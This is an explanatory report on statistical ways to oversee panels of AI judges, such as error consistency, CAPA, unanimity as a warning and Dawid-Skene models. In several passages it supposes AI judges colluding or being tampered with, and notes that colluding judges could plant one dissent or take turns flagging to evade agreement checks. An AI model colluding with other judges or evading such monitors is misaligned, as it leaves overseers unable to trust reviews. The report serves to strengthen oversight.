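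On the flawed changes alone, error consistency is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Measuring the flawed changes separately matters even more when flaws are rare. If 1% of the changes are flawed, error consistency over all 1,000 changes rises only from about 0.00 to 0.02.

With only two possible verdicts, two judges that agree are either both right or both wrong, so c_obs is the agreement rate and can be calculated without an answer key. The chance term depends on the judges' accuracy, so it does need an answer key. Guessing the accuracy instead is unreliable. If an overseer guessed that the independent reviewers were 92% accurate, error consistency would be 0.20, higher than the true figure for the correlated pair. A guess of 94% would give −0.04.

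In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret error consistency using a model of copying. For two equally accurate judges, a value of 0.5 is what one would expect if the second copied half of the first's results, right or wrong, and produced the rest independently. This is only a model, and a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that either judge copied. Unequal judges are harder to compare because error consistency can't be high when their accuracies differ greatly. It is always zero if only one judge is perfect, and undefined if both are.

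Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with 16 convolutional neural networks that classify images. The networks' errors resembled one another more than people's errors did. The highest error consistency, 0.79, was between two networks with different designs. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard network. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that combining several such networks might help less than one would hope.

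### CAPA

Language models often choose among several answers and attach a probability to each, but error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer a model chooses or for the probabilities. Suppose two models take a test with ten options per question. They answer the same half of the questions correctly and always choose different wrong answers on the other half. Their error consistency is 1, the maximum, although they never choose the same wrong answer.

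Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. It keeps the same overall formula,

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

but changes both terms. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

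c_obs = the average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o.

The chance term uses p̄₁ and p̄₂, the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. It assumes that each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong options:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1).

In the ten-option example, CAPA would be 0.31 if both models were certain of every answer. Again, only the chance term requires labels. CAPA is identical to error consistency when judges only pass or flag and give no probabilities, so it would add nothing for the two code reviewers.

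Because CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to answers, it can be zero even for two identical models. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, their observed agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the chance term is also 0.52. CAPA can therefore rise because models become more confident, even if their preferred answers are no more alike. Goel and colleagues also report a version that uses only each model's top answer, which helps to rule out greater confidence as the explanation for their results.

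### Do judges favour models that resemble them?

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to test whether a judge is more lenient towards models that make similar mistakes. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, that also made sense without the answer options. They compared 9 judges with 39 models in three steps:

1. Each model answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave its accuracy and its similarity to each judge.
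2. Each model answered them again in its own words.
3. Each judge marked those free-form answers as right or wrong without seeing a reference answer. The share it marked right was the model's score from that judge.

The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84 across the judges, although an appendix gives 0.9. Much of this correlation may be legitimate, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still positive for every judge, ranging from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B. The lowest figure is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

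In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower on the multiple-choice questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

This looks like favouritism, but the study controlled for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges marked free-form answers. Goel and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well on free-form answers, and five of the nine judges belong to those two families. Some of the extra credit may therefore have been deserved, though this explains less well why the Llama and Ministral judges showed the same pattern.

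The study also compares a judge with the model it judges, rather than with another judge. This implies that two code reviewers could have fairly independent blind spots and still both be lenient towards a coding agent that resembles each of them.

#### Learning from a different supervisor

Similarity also mattered when one model trained another. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from labels written by a weaker one and often outperforms it. Goel and colleagues trained three students of 7–9 billion parameters on labels from each of four supervisors of roughly 1–3 billion, using 15 language tasks. The students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation shrank to −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy, so similarity itself explains much less of the gain than the first figure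 suggests.

On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and gained 7.4 points, although their supervisors were only 4.1 points ahead at the start. To see where the gain came from, Goel and colleagues also trained versions of the students on correct labels. On questions that these versions still got wrong, the students with weak supervisors answered correctly 42.2% of the time when the supervisor was right, but only about 12% of the time when the supervisor was also wrong. The difference suggests that the students learned information from their supervisors that they did not already have.

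#### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Error consistency and the version of CAPA based on top answers also rose with accuracy.

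Question difficulty did not appear to explain the trend, which was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. They doubt that changing the architecture alone would restore diversity, though their evidence is limited and somewhat mixed. An instruction-tuned Falcon model with the newer Mamba architecture had a CAPA of about 0.06 with comparable Llama and Mistral models, compared with about 0.17 for a Falcon transformer.

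All the models in these experiments had open weights, and the nine judges date from 2024 and have at most 72 billion parameters. The results are also correlational. Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

Later work with newer models does find that the choice of judge matters. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether models go beyond what the user asked for. In one category of task, GPT-5.5 ranked first under all three judges, but its lead over the second-best model was 25.5 points under GPT-5.4, 8.2 under Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 under Kimi K2.6. This pattern fits a preference for related models, though the comparison covers only 50 dialogues and the other two judges may have their own biases. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that bias may also depend on whether the judge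 and the model it is judging generate text in the same way.

Agreement among judges does not rule out such biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared AI and human ratings of the same texts. The AI judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings did not. If several judges share these tendencies, a high kappa between them may partly reflect those tendencies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the same objection to treating a judge's approval of a related model as independent verification.

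### How precise is a kappa?

Even an overseer who knew what kappa to expect from independent judges would need a lot of data to detect a departure from it. With 1,000 changes, the 95% confidence interval around the reviewers' kappa of 0.46 runs from about 0.38 to 0.55, which includes the kappa of 0.54 expected with correlated errors. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 2,500 changes, or roughly 80,000 if only 1% of changes were flawed. At that prevalence, both reviewers would flag only about nine of 1,000 changes, and the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.20.

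Published confidence intervals may also be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues note that statisticians later found an error in Cohen's original formula for the interval, but that influential publications kept using it. Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that researchers also misuse the standard variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which is not valid for confidence intervals.

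Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample of items from the original one, with replacement, recalculating the measure, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. In their simulations of error consistency, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. For small samples and very accurate classifiers, the bootstrap values were too low on average, because some of the new samples contained no errors by one of the classifiers. When Klein and colleagues applied the method to published comparisons of vision models, many of the reported differences were not statistically significant.

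Rare flaws make this worse for an overseer, because the most informative comparison uses only the flawed changes. If the true error consistency on those changes is 0.5, labeling 100 of them gives an interval from about 0.29 to 0.71. With only 10 labeled, the interval would rule out very little.

### Why one threshold does not fit every task

A fixed kappa threshold can mislead an overseer because kappa depends on how common flaws are. Suppose the overseer investigates any pair of judges with a kappa above 0.5. If half the changes were flawed, two reviewers with the assumed error rates and independent errors would have a kappa of 0.58 and be investigated. Two reviewers that missed exactly the same flaws would not be investigated at 1% prevalence, where their kappa would be 0.13.

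Setting a minimum kappa has the same problem. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 AI judges with the labels in three benchmarks. If an overseer required a kappa of at least 0.6, every judge would fail on MT-Bench, 10 would pass on JudgeBench, and all 21 would pass on RewardBench. The ranking of the judges does not carry over reliably between benchmarks either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and near the bottom on JudgeBench.

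Norman and colleagues emphasise that kappa on MT-Bench was 34 to 41 points lower than the share of verdicts that matched the human labels. Chance explains only part of that gap, because their matching rate leaves out the comparisons that people called ties. If the three labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.48 would mean that a judge matched about 65% of all the labels, compared with 85% when ties are excluded.

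A sensible threshold would have to start from the kappa that independent judges of the same quality would reach on the same task. Calculating this kappa requires the prevalence and the judges' error rates, which an overseer without an answer key does not have.

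## The case for treating unusually high agreement as a warning

If the two code reviewers make errors independently, they should give different verdicts on about 118 of the 1,000 changes. An overseer who counted only 20 disagreements would have reason to ask why. The reviewers might be better than the overseer thought, or something might be pushing them towards the same verdict whether or not it is right. This is why Gradient Institute advises treating unanimity as a possible warning.

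### When another vote makes things worse

Suppose the team uses a larger panel of judges, each with the same error rates as the two reviewers. There is a 1% chance that the whole panel is compromised and accepts every change, perhaps because someone has tampered with the judges' shared instructions or the judges are colluding. Otherwise, their errors are independent. If every judge accepts a change, how likely is it to be flawed?

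For five judges, Bayes' rule gives the answer in four steps:

1. If the panel is working, all five judges accept a flawed change with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 and a sound one with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774.
2. If the panel is compromised, both probabilities are 1.
3. Allowing for both possibilities, all five accept a flawed change with probability 0.99 × 0.00032 + 0.01 = 0.0103, and a sound one with probability 0.99 × 0.774 + 0.01 = 0.776.
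4. Since 10% of changes are flawed, the chance that a unanimously accepted change is flawed is (0.1 × 0.0103) / (0.1 × 0.0103 + 0.9 × 0.776) = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

For n judges, the chance is

0.1(0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01) / [0.1(0.99 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.01) + 0.9(0.99 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.01)].

| Judges, all accepting | Chance of a flaw if panels are never compromised | Chance that the panel is compromised | Chance of a flaw |
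|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.3% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| 10 | Below 0.00001% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 20 | Below 0.00001% | 3.0% | 0.30% |

With up to five judges, each extra acceptance is reassuring because it makes an honest mistake less likely. But with five judges, about 97% of the flawed changes that pass unanimously do so because the panel is compromised, and adding judges can't stop those. Adding judges also makes unanimity rarer on sound changes, because each working judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging one. A working panel unanimously accepts 77% of sound changes with five judges but only 36% with 20. Unanimous acceptance by 20 judges is therefore stronger evidence of a compromised panel than unanimous acceptance by five.

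With 100 judges, the chance of a flaw would be 6.5%, and with more it would approach 10%, the same as with no review. The effect is modest at realistic panel sizes. A change that 20 judges accept is twice as likely to be flawed as one that five accept, but still much less likely to be flawed than an unreviewed change.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that compromised judges fail completely. If each of them still caught 10% of flaws independently, the chance of a flaw would keep falling as the panel grew, from 0.09% with five judges to 0.04% with 20. If instead working judges made no false flags, the chance would level off at 0.11% and never rise. The assumed 1% chance of compromise affects the pattern less. If it were 0.1%, the chance of a flaw would be roughly a tenth as large for big panels and would start to rise after six judges instead of five.

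In the model, a change is less likely to be flawed when one of ten judges flags it than when all ten accept it. The chance of a flaw is about 0.0001% with one flag and 0.18% with none, because a single flag rules out a compromised panel. An overseer shouldn't rely on this in practice, since colluding judges could arrange for one of them to dissent.

A long run of unanimous verdicts is much stronger evidence of compromise than a single unanimous verdict. A working panel of five judges unanimously accepts about 70% of changes. If a panel unanimously accepted 20 changes in a row, the chance that it was compromised would rise from 1% to about 93%, assuming that a compromised panel stays compromised. The run would be much weaker evidence if the judges failed only on certain changes, such as those from one author.

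### The published argument

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the general problem, which they call a hidden failure state. Their first example is a Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is right 70% of the time, but 1% of pots contain a contaminant that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive results in a row. Further positive results make contamination more likely, and confidence falls back towards 50%.

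Their main example is a police line-up. Based on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are biased, so that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 59% after ten.

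Unanimity becomes suspicious with far fewer people in witness line-ups than in code review. Ten reliable witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 line-ups. Ten working code reviewers would all accept a sound change 60% of the time. An overseer should therefore worry more about unanimity on difficult questions, where honest judges often disagree, than about unanimous acceptance of routine changes.

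Gunn and colleagues connect their result to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted a defendant whom all of them found guilty. In their model, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity, so the rule has some statistical basis. They caution that the votes were not really independent, because the judges talked to one another, and that the model's exact curves are unlikely to be right.

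They also show that repeating a test cannot make it more reliable than the equipment that runs it. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But they estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month that a memory fault could make the program accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated error, and extra rounds don't make such a fault less likely.

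The argument is sound, but the failure rates in the line-up and court examples are assumptions. Gunn and colleagues also treat failure as all or nothing. They acknowledge that real biases vary in strength, and that the result would then depend heavily on how common each strength is. An overseer of AI judges has the same difficulty, because the calculation needs a probability of compromise that nobody has measured.

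### How examiners detect copying

Exam boards avoid that difficulty by asking how often two students would give the same answers if neither had copied. Wesolowsky (2000), in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, estimates each student's chance of getting each question right from the student's total score and the question's difficulty. If these chances are p₁ and p₂, the probability of matching answers is

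p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) Σ wₜ²,

where wₜ is the share of wrong answers that choose option t. Adding these probabilities over all questions gives the expected number of matches. In one class, two students matched on 47 of 50 questions when the model expected 26.

*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) proves that counting matching answers is the most powerful test for copying between two given students if the match probabilities are known. In practice, examiners have to estimate those probabilities, and a bad estimate can lead to a false accusation. Detection is harder when the suspects are an unknown subgroup. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) write in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that they know of no test for collusion among AI agents that is best in every case.

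*Statistical techniques for studying anomaly in test results* (He, Meadows and Black, 2018), a review for England's exam regulator, describes several indices of copying. The indices differ in which matching answers they count and in what they hold fixed when calculating the expected number of matches.

| Index | Matches counted | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff's B | Wrong answers | The two students' numbers of wrong answers, multiplied together |
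| K-index | Wrong answers | The suspected copier's number of wrong answers |
| ω | All answers | The other student's answers, the suspected copier's ability and the properties of each question |
| M4 | Right and wrong answers, counted separately | Both students' abilities and the properties of each question |

Matching wrong answers are usually better evidence of copying than matching right answers, because students who know the material will give the same right answers without copying. Zopluoglu (2019), in *Computation of the Response Similarity Index M4 in R*, gives an example with eight questions. If two students share five right answers and no wrong ones, the probability of a result at least that extreme without copying is 0.53. If they share five wrong answers and no right ones, it is 0.004.

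The same is true of the code reviewers. Suppose that the second reviewer either works independently or copies every verdict from the first. A copier always matches, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often an independent reviewer would match:

| What both reviewers do | Chance that an independent second reviewer matches | How many times likelier a match is with copying |
|---|---|---|
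| Accept a sound change | 95% | 1.05 |
| Flag a flawed change | 80% | 1.25 |
| Accept a flawed change | 20% | 5 |
| Flag a sound change | 5% | 20 |

One shared false flag is stronger evidence of copying than 50 shared acceptances of sound changes. But an overseer of AI judges usually lacks the answer key that an examiner has, and so can't tell shared errors from shared successes. Without the key, a shared flag is only 1.9 times as likely with copying as without it, and a shared acceptance only 1.07 times as likely.

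Written comments could recover some of the lost evidence. Two reviewers may both flag a change because they found the same real bug, but if they describe the same nonexistent bug, they are less likely to have erred independently. CAPA uses similar information by accounting for which wrong option two models choose.

These methods miss much copying. In simulations that He and colleagues describe, ω detected about 58% of copiers who had copied a fifth of an 80-question test, with a 5% false positive rate. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) describes the K-index as a measure used by the testing company ETS. The K-index has nothing to count if the copied paper contains no wrong answers. Wesolowsky concedes that no purely statistical method can detect the copying of a perfect paper. An overseer would care less about that failure, because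 judges that copy correct verdicts do no immediate harm.

### How economists test for bid rigging

Construction firms bidding for the same contract often submit similar bids because they are pricing the same job. In *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003), Bajari and Ye therefore test whether bids are still related after accounting for costs. Competing firms' bids should be independent once the analysis includes everything the firms publicly know about one another's costs. Cartel members may break this pattern by submitting phony bids to appear competitive.

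Bajari and Ye applied the test to road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They predicted each bid from factors such as the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity and its nearest rival's distance, then checked whether the prediction errors of each pair of firms were correlated. Four of the 23 pairs failed at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

The correlation was negative in all four pairs. It was −0.52 in the pair that had met most often, on 67 contracts. Bajari and Ye suggest that phony bidding could explain this, since one firm must bid high when its partner bids low. Collusion among AI judges could also produce too little agreement, for example if they took turns flagging changes so that none of them looked lenient. An overseer who watched only for excess agreement would miss this kind of collusion.

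A second test checks whether a firm's bids depend on who its rivals are when those rivals' costs are the same. One more pair of firms failed this test. The owners of all three firms in the two most suspicious pairs had previously been penalized for bid rigging. But when Bajari and Ye compared full models of competition and collusion, using industry experts' beliefs about profit margins, they found that the probability of competition was close to 1. Failing a test was therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of collusion.

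Missing information can also cause false alarms. The first version of the analysis produced many failures. Contractors pointed out that it ignored firms' familiarity with state regulations, so Bajari and Ye added a measure of each firm's past work in the state.

For AI judges, the most important missing variable is the ground truth. The two reviewers' verdicts have a correlation of 0.46 even when their errors are independent, because both respond to the same bugs. A test that controlled for each change's size and programming language, but not for whether it was flawed, would flag honest judges as colluding.

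Passing both tests doesn't prove that firms are competing either, because the bids would still pass if every firm calculated its competitive bid and then added 10%. *Missing Bids*, a later paper on the same problem, avoids some of Bajari and Ye's assumptions about what firms know and instead calculates bounds on the extent of non-competitive behaviour.

### How much agreement to expect

Critics can object that unanimity often has innocent causes, such as easy items or able judges. If each judge wrongly flagged 1% of sound changes instead of 5%, a working panel of five would unanimously accept 86% of all changes instead of 70%. An overseer who expected 70% might mistake this improvement for collusion.

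Defenders of the warning can reply that the overseer should set the expected rate separately for each type of item, as examiners do for each question. This matters most for large panels. Suppose half the sound changes are easy, with a false-flag rate of 1%, and half are hard, with a rate of 9%. The average is still 5%, so an overseer who used it would expect a panel of 20 to accept 36% of sound changes unanimously. Honest, independent judges would actually accept 48% unanimously, made up of 82% of the easy changes and 15% of the hard ones. Over 900 sound changes, that is about 114 more unanimous acceptances than expected, without any common cause.

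The expected rate also depends on which judges the overseer uses for comparison. *Relationships of Examinee Pair Characteristics and Item Response Similarity* (Allen, 2012) describes norms for response similarity on the ACT, an American college admissions test. The norms come from pairs of students who attended the same school but took the test in different places, so they could not have copied from each other. Each combination of scores has its own norm, and mathematics alone has 820.

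Allen then looked at what else makes answers similar. Pairs from the same school were 35–65% more likely than other pairs to exceed a similarity threshold that only one pair in 1,000 was meant to exceed, and copying did not appear to explain this. About two in 1,000 pairs of twins exceeded it. Nearly all the twins took the test in the same place as each other, so some may have copied, although Allen had removed the most suspicious pairs.

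Wesolowsky reports that accused students often say their answers were similar because they had studied together. But in more than 40 classes, all but one of the pairs that the method flagged had been sitting next to each other. If studying together were enough to trigger an accusation, many flagged pairs should have been sitting apart. A shared education does have a modest effect, but Wesolowsky set a very strict threshold, which that effect alone would rarely reach. A class of 400 contains 79,800 pairs, so a looser threshold would accuse many innocent students. A panel of 20 judges contains 190 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag nine or ten by chance.

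Like twins taking the same test, AI judges may give similar answers without communicating, particularly if they are copies of one model. An overseer could follow the ACT's approach by running the same judges in isolation and recording how often they agree. If they agreed more when they could communicate, that would suggest they were influencing one another. But this baseline already includes agreement caused by blind spots the judges share from training, so the comparison would not reveal those blind spots. A baseline that assumes independent errors would count that agreement as excess, but it would not show whether shared blind spots or collusion caused it.

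Any baseline has its own margin of error. Although the ACT norms are based on thousands of pairs for each combination of scores, Allen found that a normal curve fitted the extremes badly. On the mathematics test, results more than three standard deviations above the mean were typically about four times as common as the curve predicted.

An overseer of AI judges would have far less data. Suppose one judge reviews 200 changes of a certain type that humans have confirmed are sound, and wrongly flags 10. The 95% confidence interval for its false-flag rate runs from about 2% to 8%. If the other judges have the same rate, an honest panel of 20 could unanimously accept anywhere from 19% to 67% of sound changes. Testing all 20 judges on the same changes would narrow that range, but by how much depends on whether their errors are independent, which is what the overseer is trying to find out.

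## The case for modelling the votes: Dawid-Skene and its successors

To tell whether two judges agree too often, an overseer needs to know how often each one errs, which normally requires an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate error rates without one. The paper dealt with patient records, where observers make errors and the true answer may be unavailable.

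The Dawid-Skene method uses the judges' votes to estimate both the likely verdicts and each judge's error rates, since knowing either would make the other easy to estimate. It starts with a guess at the verdicts, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the verdicts, and repeats the last two steps. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) calls the method one of the most popular ways to combine labels from several annotators.

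### The model and how to fit it

The unknowns are the prevalence πₖ of each correct verdict k and a confusion matrix for each judge. The matrix lists how likely the judge is to give each verdict when a particular verdict is correct. A code reviewer's matrix is determined by two numbers, the share of flawed changes and the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags.

Let θⱼₖ(y) be the probability that judge j gives verdict y when k is correct, and let yᵢⱼ be the verdict that judge j actually gave on item i. The likelihood of all the votes is then

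∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼₖ(yᵢⱼ).

*Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, derives this formula. For each possible correct verdict, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the judges' votes and weights the product by how common that verdict is. It sums the weighted products for each item, then multiplies the sums across items. Multiplying across judges is valid only if their votes are conditionally independent given the correct verdict.

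The fitting algorithm, called expectation-maximisation or EM, looks for the prevalence and confusion matrices that make the observed votes most likely:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Treating that guess as correct, calculate the prevalence and each judge's confusion matrix.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each verdict for every item, given the votes and the estimates from step 2.
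4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose the team adds a third code reviewer with the same error rates as the first two, and that all three make errors independently. On average, two or more of them will flag 96 of the 1,000 changes. If the algorithm takes those 96 as the flawed ones, each reviewer appears to catch 84.5% of flaws. After one round of updating, the estimate falls to 82.1%, and further rounds bring it to the true 80%. The fitted model then gives each change a probability of being flawed:

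| Reviewers that flag the change | Expected number of changes | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 45 | 86% |
| 1 | 131 | 7.3% |
| 0 | 772 | 0.1% |

The overseer now has estimates of the prevalence, each reviewer's two error rates and the risk in each change, which kappa and the alarms could not supply. The estimates would be less exact in practice. Even with an answer key, 100 flawed changes would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a reviewer's catch rate, and the model is fitted without one.

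### When the answer is unique

Two reviewers would not be enough to estimate the model. Their votes on a change can form four patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so the overseer observes three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two rates for each reviewer), so many combinations of values fit the votes equally well. Three reviewers can form eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

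The judges must also be better than chance. The votes would look the same if every right verdict were wrong and every wrong verdict were right, so the model can't distinguish good judges from consistently wrong ones. It is usually enough to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

The remaining condition, conditional independence, fails even for unrelated judges if some bugs are harder to spot than others, so later models such as GLAD add a difficulty parameter for each item.

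The algorithm can miss the best fit even when these conditions hold. Each round raises the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local peak, where small changes only make the fit worse. A bad first guess makes this more likely.

### Three judges and three agreement rates

The calculation is simpler if half the items are flawed and each judge is equally accurate on flawed and sound ones. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that two judges with two possible verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both err on a share e₁₂ of the items, their agreement rate is

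a₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

With independent errors, e₁₂ = e₁e₂. Writing p for a judge's accuracy, the equation becomes 2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three judges give three such equations, whose solution for judge 1 is

2p₁ − 1 = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)].

Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Judges 1 and 2 agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the items, judges 1 and 3 on 0.66, and judges 2 and 3 on 0.62. An overseer who knew only these agreement rates could calculate 2p₁ − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so p₁ = 0.9, the correct accuracy for judge 1. The same method recovers 0.8 and 0.7 for the others.

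Now suppose judges 2 and 3 tend to make the same mistakes. Their accuracies and their agreement with judge 1 don't change, but they agree with each other more often.

| Agreement of judges 2 and 3 | Their error correlation | Estimate for judge 1 (true 0.90) | Estimate for judge 2 (true 0.80) | Estimate for judge 3 (true 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
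| 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 0.87 |

The model estimates higher skill for judges 2 and 3 because they agree, and lower skill for judge 1 because it disagrees with them. At a correlation of only 0.11, judge 2's estimated skill equals judge 1's. At an agreement rate of 0.80, the model ranks the best judge last.

An overseer who used those estimates to weight the votes would do worse than one who ignored them. Judge 2's weight would be larger than the other two judges' weights combined, so the panel would always follow judge 2 and be right 80% of the time. A simple majority vote would be right 83% of the time, and judge 1 alone 90%. The model would also be overconfident: when all three judges agreed, its estimated chance of error would be 0.2%, but the true chance is 2.5%.

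In the last row, one estimated accuracy is greater than 1, which is impossible, so the overseer can tell that the assumptions have failed. But this happens only when judges 2 and 3 agree on more than about 83% of items. At 80%, the three estimates are wrong but still fit the votes perfectly.

The same problem arises with the code reviewers. Suppose the first two have an error correlation of 0.5 on flawed changes and the third is independent of both. The full Dawid-Skene model would estimate that the first two catch 91% of flaws instead of 80%, and that 8.8% of changes are flawed instead of 10%. It would classify most of the flawed changes that both miss as sound. Among the changes that all three accept, it would estimate about 0.15 flaws, while the true average would be 2.4.

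### Estimating accuracy from agreement on real data

Platanios and colleagues did not expect real errors to be independent. Without assuming independence, there are too many unknowns for the equations to determine, because every pair or larger group of judges has its own rate of joint error. Platanios and colleagues therefore choose, among the solutions that match the agreement rates, the one in which the errors are closest to independent.

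They tested the method on four classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. Each classifier decided whether a noun phrase belonged to a category, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. There were 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases in each, and the method used the classifiers' decisions but not the labels. Its estimated error rates were off by an average of 0.49 percentage points, and it ranked the classifiers correctly in every category. The formula for three independent judges, applied to three of the classifiers, was off by 2.82 points and gave some impossible error rates.

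The method was less accurate on a harder task, in which classifiers used brain scans to tell which of two story passages a person was reading. The average error was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11 with four.

These are good results, especially since the NELL classifiers were far from independent. But the method works only if the explanation with the most independent errors is close to the true one. In the three-judge example with an agreement rate of 0.80, there is an explanation with fully independent errors, so the method would select it and rank the best judge last.

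#### Ranking judges by their covariances

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, use covariances instead of agreement rates, which lets them drop the assumptions that half the items are flawed and that errors are symmetric. They measure each judge by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on flawed items and its accuracy on sound ones. If verdicts take the values +1 and −1, the covariance between two conditionally independent judges is

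(1 − b²)(2β₁ − 1)(2β₂ − 1),

where β₁ and β₂ are their balanced accuracies and b is the difference between the shares of flawed and sound items.

The covariance between any two judges is therefore the product of one number for each judge and a common factor. A table of such products is a rank-one matrix, and its leading eigenvector gives the judges' numbers up to a common scale. In the three-judge example, the covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the eigenvector is proportional to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. This is enough to rank the judges if most are better than chance. Parisi and colleagues also use the numbers as voting weights, and call the result the Spectral Meta-Learner.

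The weighted vote also gives the EM algorithm a better first guess than a majority vote. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers labelling 600 items, with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8, so some were worse than chance. The classifier that the eigenvector ranked first was the best in at least 80% of runs. When a third of the classifiers belonged to a cartel that aimed at a false set of labels, EM sometimes settled on a poor answer if it started from the majority vote, but starting from the weighted vote avoided most of these failures. On each of 17 real datasets labelled by 33 machine-learning algorithms, the weighted start led to a median balanced accuracy at least as high as the majority start did.

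The cartel in these simulations was easy to discount because its target was unrelated to the truth. The weighted vote was almost perfect with a cartel of 20%, but every method failed once the cartel was large enough. Judges that colluded only on changes from one author would be harder to discount, since their verdicts on nearly all other changes would be correct.

### Groups of judges with a common source

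The methods so far either assume that the judges are independent or depart from that assumption as little as possible. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, instead sort the judges into groups. The judges in a group share a hidden source, as students might share a teacher, and each judge reports the source's answer with some errors of its own. Judges in the same group can therefore make the same mistakes, but the model assumes that the sources are independent of one another given the true answer.

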